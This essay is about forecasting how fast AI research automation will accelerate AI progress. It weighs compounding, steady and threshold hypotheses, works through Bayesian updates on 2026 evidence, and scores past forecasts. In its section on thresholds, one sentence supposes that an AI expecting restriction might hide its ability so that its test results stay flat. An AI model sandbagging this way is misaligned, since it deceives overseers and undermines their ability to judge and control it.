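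**A one-time gain.** In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI research labour caused the recent acceleration. On Epoch AI's public index, frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but only OpenAI's models sped up then. Few people would credit coding agents for that change, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company therefore accelerated once, and Anthropic may just have begun large-scale training for reasoning later.

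This explanation fits the public data well, though METR, which saw internal evidence, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. OpenAI could provide a good test because its researchers now use agents heavily too. If agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress in OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time. If it hasn't by the end of 2027, a one-time gain would look much more likely.

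**Compute limits.** Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses Redwood Research's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, and concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

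If better algorithms supply two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If research compute stays on its previous trend, that requires a 5.3-fold labour uplift. If research compute grows in proportion to the labour uplift, a 2.5-fold uplift is enough. Without the extra compute, the same 2.5-fold uplift would speed up algorithmic progress by 2.5^0.55, or 1.66 times, and raise the overall pace by 44%. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't rule out a contribution from research compute, because experiments use separate compute.

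Tadepalli's argument also weakens one of Davidson's conclusions. Davidson argues that the strongest bottleneck views are ruled out because extra labour has already doubled the pace without hitting a compute bottleneck. But if compute grew alongside labour, the past year was not a test of what labour can do alone. Even without this objection, Davidson thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, or that some of the best algorithms might emerge only at larger scales. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

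If returns to research diminish fast enough as ideas get harder to find, growing AI labour will only maintain the new pace. Davidson sees some recent evidence against this, because reinforcement learning made progress easier than he had expected. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role in the acceleration should conclude that something else made research more productive. That is fair for the past year, but finding one productive method does not guarantee finding another. A constant pace in 2027, despite rising labour uplift and compute, would be strong evidence for diminishing returns.

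**Gains confined to well-specified tasks.** In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work in building general AI lies in defining good measures, not in improving scores on them. He replies that AI research already has good measures, such as a model's loss on unseen text, and that methods invented for one task often work on others. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation. His reply is convincing for the early stage of training, where researchers are trying to reduce loss, but less convincing for work whose results take months to judge.

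ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much the objection matters. The model separates judging whether a small-scale gain will carry over to a large model from judging whether a better score means a more useful model. In the baseline, AI gets better at judging usefulness only a sixth as fast as it gets better at judging scale. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything then arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve equally fast, it arrives in June 2027. Forecasters can look for this lag by checking whether benchmark scores rise faster than success on real research tasks.

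### What each side expects in 2027

The fast side has made predictions that it could clearly fail:

- Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.
- Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and gets Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly near-full automation by the end of the year.
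- Mowshowitz himself puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Todd's extrapolation should be easy to check if Anthropic keeps publishing the figures. Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those figures reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% late that year. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a technology spreads, would have reached 50% in October 2026. If the share stalled at 40%, AI would probably still be bad at the remaining work.

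Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the slower side in an interview titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off runaway software progress on roughly fixed compute within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His opponent in the interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

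Erdil's predictions about games and laundry would not separate the two sides, because someone who expects superintelligence would expect those abilities too. His view mainly predicts that, at the end of 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI would still lose most of their research progress if their researchers left, and that the pace of research will not have doubled several more times.

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff recently underestimated the pace of progress. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors justify a larger update towards fast progress, but they also show that the forecasters' models poorly captured the process they are now used to extrapolate.

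### Published indicators

Forecasters have proposed several other things to track. Each has a different weakness.

Redwood Research suggests asking well-informed employees how much AI speeds them up, after correcting for low-value work they would not otherwise have done. Greenblatt would expect AI to arrive much sooner if the answer were far higher than he thinks, and he thinks some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the answer were far lower. An indicator is especially useful when both sides say beforehand that it would change their minds. But employees' estimates of their own speed are unreliable, so researchers would need to check the survey against timed work.

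*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research with a task list modeled on O\*NET, the US database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Such a list could identify bottleneck tasks that an average could hide. For example, automating 90% of the listed tasks might barely change the pace of research if the remaining 10% are the bottlenecks.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI precise enough to be proved wrong. It also sets out what progress would have to look like before the deadline. Such intermediate predictions let forecasters start updating before the final date, and Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for not making any.

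Patel suggests tests that do not depend on how the AI is built, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. These tests measure general ability, so they would show that AI was improving broadly, but not that it was speeding up its own development.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, would measure how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. This measure is closer to what most people care about, but on the fast view it is a late indicator, since AI could transform AI research before it changes factories.

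Sceptics of short timelines have often cited four weaknesses of language models: a lack of original ideas, unreliability, poor performance on unfamiliar problems, and little benefit from extra working time. AI has since overcome some of these. Patel notes that it solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. The last weakness is still a useful test for AI research, because most agents in METR's July experiment gained little from the last part of their budgets.

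### Why a threshold is hard to see coming

The threshold and steady hypotheses predict the same observations until the jump, so forecasters have to look for the missing ability. It might improve smoothly without visible effects. Suppose a company acts only on research ideas above a certain standard, and the average quality of an AI's ideas rises by one standard deviation with each generation.

| Average idea, relative to the standard | Share of ideas good enough to use |
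|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations below | 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 below | 1 in 740 |
| 2 below | 1 in 44 |
| 1 below | 1 in 6 |
| Equal to the standard | 1 in 2 |

Staff would have little reason to read the AI's ideas in the first three generations, but might rely on them by the fifth. Researchers could see this change coming only if they also rated the bad ideas, without knowing whether a person or an AI proposed each one. A rise from 1 to 3 on a six-point scale would be a useful warning even if the company rejected every idea.

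Some people who expect a threshold accept that automating engineering could double researchers' output, but think a tenfold increase is impossible while people still choose the research directions. A labour uplift near ten would refute this version of the threshold view. Cotra estimates an uplift of about ten for Anthropic, but it could be only about 2.5 if experiment compute grew as Tadepalli suggests. Figures for Anthropic's research compute would therefore help test both the threshold view and the compute objection.

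The positive sign these people accept is AI that can reliably pick the best ideas from a large number. This sign is less useful as a warning because, by the time it appeared, they would consider the threshold already crossed and human researchers nearly unnecessary. An AI that expected people to restrict it might also hide this ability, and its test results would then stay flat.

A better early sign would be how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per point, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress. Lifland and colleagues infer that this gain has been growing. Extrapolating that growth, they project a Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027, or in July if almost all the speed-up came within the past year. Estimating the gain again every few months could show it approaching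 15% before the overall pace of progress jumped.

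## A worked update on the evidence of 2026

The observations that would best distinguish the steady, compounding and threshold hypotheses won't be available until late 2027. Until then, a forecaster has to rely on weaker evidence. The example below updates one set of odds through 2026, and all its probabilities are illustrative.

The forecaster starts the year with a 50% chance that progress is steady, 30% that it is compounding and 20% that a threshold lies ahead. She assumes each result is equally likely under the steady and threshold hypotheses, so she needs only one likelihood ratio per result, for compounding against either of the others. She multiplies her probability of compounding by that ratio, then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 100%.

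### Four results in date order

By June, agents had shared credit for four records on the speedrun's main track, Prime Intellect's agents had briefly led the optimizer track, and Recursive's system had beaten the best public time. She thinks a handful of records by mid-2026 had an 88% chance under compounding and an 80% chance otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

In METR's cost experiment in July, the best agent gained about 1.5% and then nearly stopped improving. If progress were compounding, agents should keep finding improvements at larger budgets, so she gives such an early plateau a 64% chance under compounding and 80% otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. She doesn't set the ratio lower because slightly older models had gained nothing, so the plateau was rising.

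**Prime Intellect's comparison in August: 1.2.** In Prime Intellect's full table of results, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments in its best run and Fable 5 ran 811, yet Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap to the human record. In the first 24 hours, Fable 5 removed 280 steps and the older Opus 4.8 removed 110. Better models got more out of each attempt, which compounding requires. She would use a ratio of 1.5 if this were the first speedrun result she had seen, but she lowers it to 1.2 because this result overlaps with the earlier ones.

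**METR's assessment of Anthropic in November: 3.** This ratio comes from a short calculation. She supposes that by autumn the pace should be about 1.1 times the old rate under the steady and threshold hypotheses, and 1.5 times under compounding. METR estimated about 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. If that range has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing the truth, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.35 on a logarithmic scale. The likelihood of the estimate is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is its distance from the prediction in standard deviations:

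- Steady or threshold: z = ln(2/1.1) / 0.35 = 1.71, so the likelihood is 0.23.
- Compounding: z = ln(2/1.5) / 0.35 = 0.82, so the likelihood is 0.71.

The ratio is about 3.

| After | Ratio for compounding | Steady | Compounding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Records up to June | 1.1 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| METR's cost experiment | 0.8 | 52% | 27% | 21% |
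| Prime Intellect's comparison | 1.2 | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 3 | 30% | 58% | 12% |

By the end of August her probability is almost back where it started. Nearly all of the year's change comes from the November assessment, so the error she assigns to that estimate matters more than her decisions about speedruns. If she used only the 95% interval for Anthropic's benchmark index, 1.5 to 2.8, the ratio would be above 100, because that interval doesn't account for disagreement about how to analyse the data. If she used the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models, the ratio would be about 1.2 and her probability would finish at 35%.

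### Dependent evidence

Counting every record separately would have badly misled her. If she had given each of the six results up to June a ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them, the combined ratio would have been 1.5⁶, or 11.4. Her probability of compounding would then have reached 83% before METR had measured the pace.

Those six results share causes. They come from one contest, where small improvements were still available and agents had recently become able to run long searches. If one team's agent could find a 1% gain, other teams' agents probably could too, whichever hypothesis is true. A rough correction uses ρ (rho), the correlation between the results once the hypothesis is fixed. Then n equally correlated results are worth

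n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six results and a ρ of 0.8, that is 6/5, or 1.2. Six records at 1.1 each then have a combined ratio of 1.1^1.2, or 1.12, barely more than one record alone.

For results of different kinds, she can estimate how probable each one was given the hypothesis *and everything she had already seen*. Before any speedrun news, she might have given a result as good as Fable 5's a 30% chance under compounding and 20% otherwise. But she had already seen agents lead the same track in May, so she expected a newer model to do well under either hypothesis. Her figures rise to 36% and 30%, which gives the ratio of 1.2.

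The November assessment overlaps less with the speedruns, but it does overlap with other reports from Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5. A forecaster who had already updated on that figure should use a ratio below 3 for the November assessment. Commentary on METR's report should not change her forecast again unless it adds data or finds a mistake.

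### A sceptic and a believer in a jump

Two other readers apply the same four ratios. The sceptic starts at 80% for steady progress, and the other reader starts at 60% for a threshold. To turn their views into forecasts of takeoff speed, suppose that once AI can replace a company's coding staff, the chance of reaching superintelligence in under two years is 10% if progress is steady, 50% if it is compounding and 70% if there is a threshold.

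| Reader | Steady | Compounding | Threshold | Takeoff under two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, start of 2026 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Sceptic, after November | 66% | 26% | 8% | 25% |
| Original forecaster, start of 2026 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 34% |
| Original forecaster, after November | 30% | 58% | 12% | 40% |
| Expects a jump, start of 2026 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 54% |
| Expects a jump, after November | 14% | 44% | 42% | 53% |

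Both of the new readers more than double their probability of compounding, but only the sceptic now thinks a short takeoff is more likely than before. The reader who expected a jump thinks it very slightly less likely, because she has moved towards a hypothesis under which a short takeoff is less likely. The gap between their probabilities of a short takeoff narrows from 34 percentage points to 28.

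The two readers are no closer than they were at the start of the year on whether a threshold lies ahead. The sceptic still thinks steady progress is eight times as likely as a threshold, and the other reader still thinks a threshold is three times as likely as steady progress. The strongest models' better experimental judgement in August might be a sign of an approaching threshold, but even a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for it would only raise her odds from 3 to 3.6.

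They might also disagree about the ratios. Someone who expects a jump could interpret the November doubling as the start of it, and so give the threshold hypothesis the same ratio of 3 as compounding. Her probability of a threshold would rise to 68%, and her probability of a short takeoff to 61%. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI had not yet reached full autonomy in the most important parts of training, because the jump is supposed to come after AI gains the missing ability. It would be more plausible if the missing ability were something less than full autonomy.

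A strong enough result would bring the two readers' probabilities closer together. If a measurement in 2027 favoured compounding by 10 to 1 over both alternatives, the sceptic's probability of compounding would be 78% and the other reader's 89%.

### How forecasters have done so far

A forecaster can follow all these rules consistently and still be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

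| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
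| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast takeoff, underestimated AI revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd's own revenue forecast may be too high, since his median for all frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

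Shorter-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was somewhat low, at 60% against 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

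Few of these forecasts concern the speed of research itself, but Ryan Greenblatt's does. He forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below the roughly 1.7 that METR's central figures imply for AI alone. But if the estimate from all developers' models is the right one, AI's contribution is only about 1.3, at the top of his range. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

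*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study published with METR, considered the case where automated research compresses many years of progress into months. It started from the premise that, on recent trends, AI agents might match human researchers at months-long projects "in under a decade". Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, so expected timelines have shortened considerably. Forecasts worded like the earlier one are also hard to score, because "under a decade" would be equally correct whether agents took two years or nine.

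### Did discounting narrow wins cause the underestimates?

In mathematics it probably contributed. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. He says he missed because he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A forecaster who discounts speedrun records assumes a very similar gap between improving a fixed score and doing original research.

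Todd's other mistakes had causes unrelated to narrow wins. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, under steady exponential growth, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

His estimate from spring 2026 is a closer parallel. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Todd discounted to about 1.6 times in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. He concluded that AI's help probably could not explain why Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, and thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely. In November METR was confident that faster growth in training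 compute had not caused the acceleration. But Todd's estimate of 1.2 may still have been right in the spring. If AI's contribution then rose to 1.7 by November, his mistake would have been to expect that contribution to grow slowly.

Most of the forecasts Todd scored are about how soon AI reaches a certain level, whereas a takeoff forecast is about how the pace of progress changes along the way. The track record therefore suggests giving narrow wins more weight in forecasts of *when* abilities will arrive. It also suggests giving them somewhat more weight in forecasts of takeoff speed, because early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated. If the forecaster in the example had used 1.5 for both the records and Prime Intellect's comparison, she would have finished at 70% for compounding instead of 58%, so her caution could be making her estimate about 12 points too low.

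The opposite error is to treat success on easily scored tasks as a sign of rapid progress everywhere. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning could have brought METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The longest horizon that month was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress on that measure was about 50% faster than the historical rate, so he was right about the direction, but the very large jumps did not come. Similarly, someone who took Fable 5's speedrun result as a guide to research in general would have been surprised by Owen and Bye's finding that Fable 5 made no real improvement on their open-ended task.

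In 2027, a forecaster making this error would raise her probability of compounding after every record, even though the measured pace stayed level. One who discounted too much would find a reason to dismiss each new measurement of a rising pace. Either pattern is much easier to spot in a list of dated probabilities than from memory.

### Writing the forecast down

The prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has most of what a forecast needs. It specifies a quantity (the longest 50% time horizon), a cut-off date for eligible models (31 August 2026), a two-month wait for results, and a source that settles the question. Its answers are ranges of hours, and it gives the rates of progress needed to reach some of the boundaries. For example, reaching 12 hours would require the time horizon to double about every 5.3 months.

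The market's weakness is the quantity it forecasts, METR's time horizon. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 fell on the boundary between two of the market's ranges, and its 95% interval touched all six. The market can still pay out on METR's best estimate, but noise may decide who wins. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as the same amount of progress could therefore see an acceleration that comes partly from the scale.

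Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index, AECI, is a better measure of takeoff speed, though still an imperfect one. The index would grow about 29 points in 2027 at a constant pace and 42 if the pace doubled during the year, so a forecaster can use 36 points as the threshold between the two cases.

| Part of the forecast | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AECI's trend line rises by at least 36 points during 2027 |
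| Date | Models that exist by 31 December 2027, with results published by the end of March 2028 |
| Resolution source | Anthropic's published scores, on one version of the index |
| Fallback | Epoch AI's public index for Claude models, with a line drawn in advance in the same way |
| Probability | 38% |

The 38% follows from her odds after November if she gives a rise of at least 36 points a 5% chance under the steady hypothesis, 60% under compounding and 15% under the threshold hypothesis. With those figures, if the index rises by at least 36 points, her probability of compounding will go from 58% to 91%. If it doesn't, that probability will fall to 37%, and steady progress will lead at 46%. Recording these figures now will make it harder for her to explain away the result later. She chose the ratios in the worked update after seeing the results, so they lack this protection.

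She needs the fallback because a company can change its own index or stop publishing it. Anthropic might redact the answer from METR's next assessment, though that might seem a more independent source. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, and those results may not show how fast a company's internal models are improving.

A rise in AECI also wouldn't show that AI had become better at badly specified work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. She could forecast this separately, for example by predicting whether an agent's paper on one of a fixed set of unpublished research questions will be accepted by the people who originally worked on that question.

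Last, she lists what would change her probability of compounding before the deadline, and by roughly how much:

- If OpenAI's models have not sped up a second time by mid-2027, she will halve her odds, which takes her from 58% to 40%.
- If Anthropic discloses that its research compute grew in step with labour uplift, she will reduce her odds by a third, to 48%, because AI labour would then explain less of the acceleration.
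- If several developers adopt an agent's invention in large training runs, she will double her odds, to 73%.
- If METR repeats its fixed research task and a new model again cuts the time needed by almost half, she will raise her odds by a fifth, to 62%. The pilot had less review than METR's full research posts, so she gives it less weight.
- If agents set more speedrun records of the usual size, she will not change her odds at all.

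When the result is in, she can grade her forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the rise happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Her 38% would score 0.38 if the rise occurs and 0.14 if it doesn't. The sceptic, whose odds imply 20%, would score 0.64 or 0.04. One result could easily favour the worse forecaster, so both should make many such forecasts, some of them resolving every few months.
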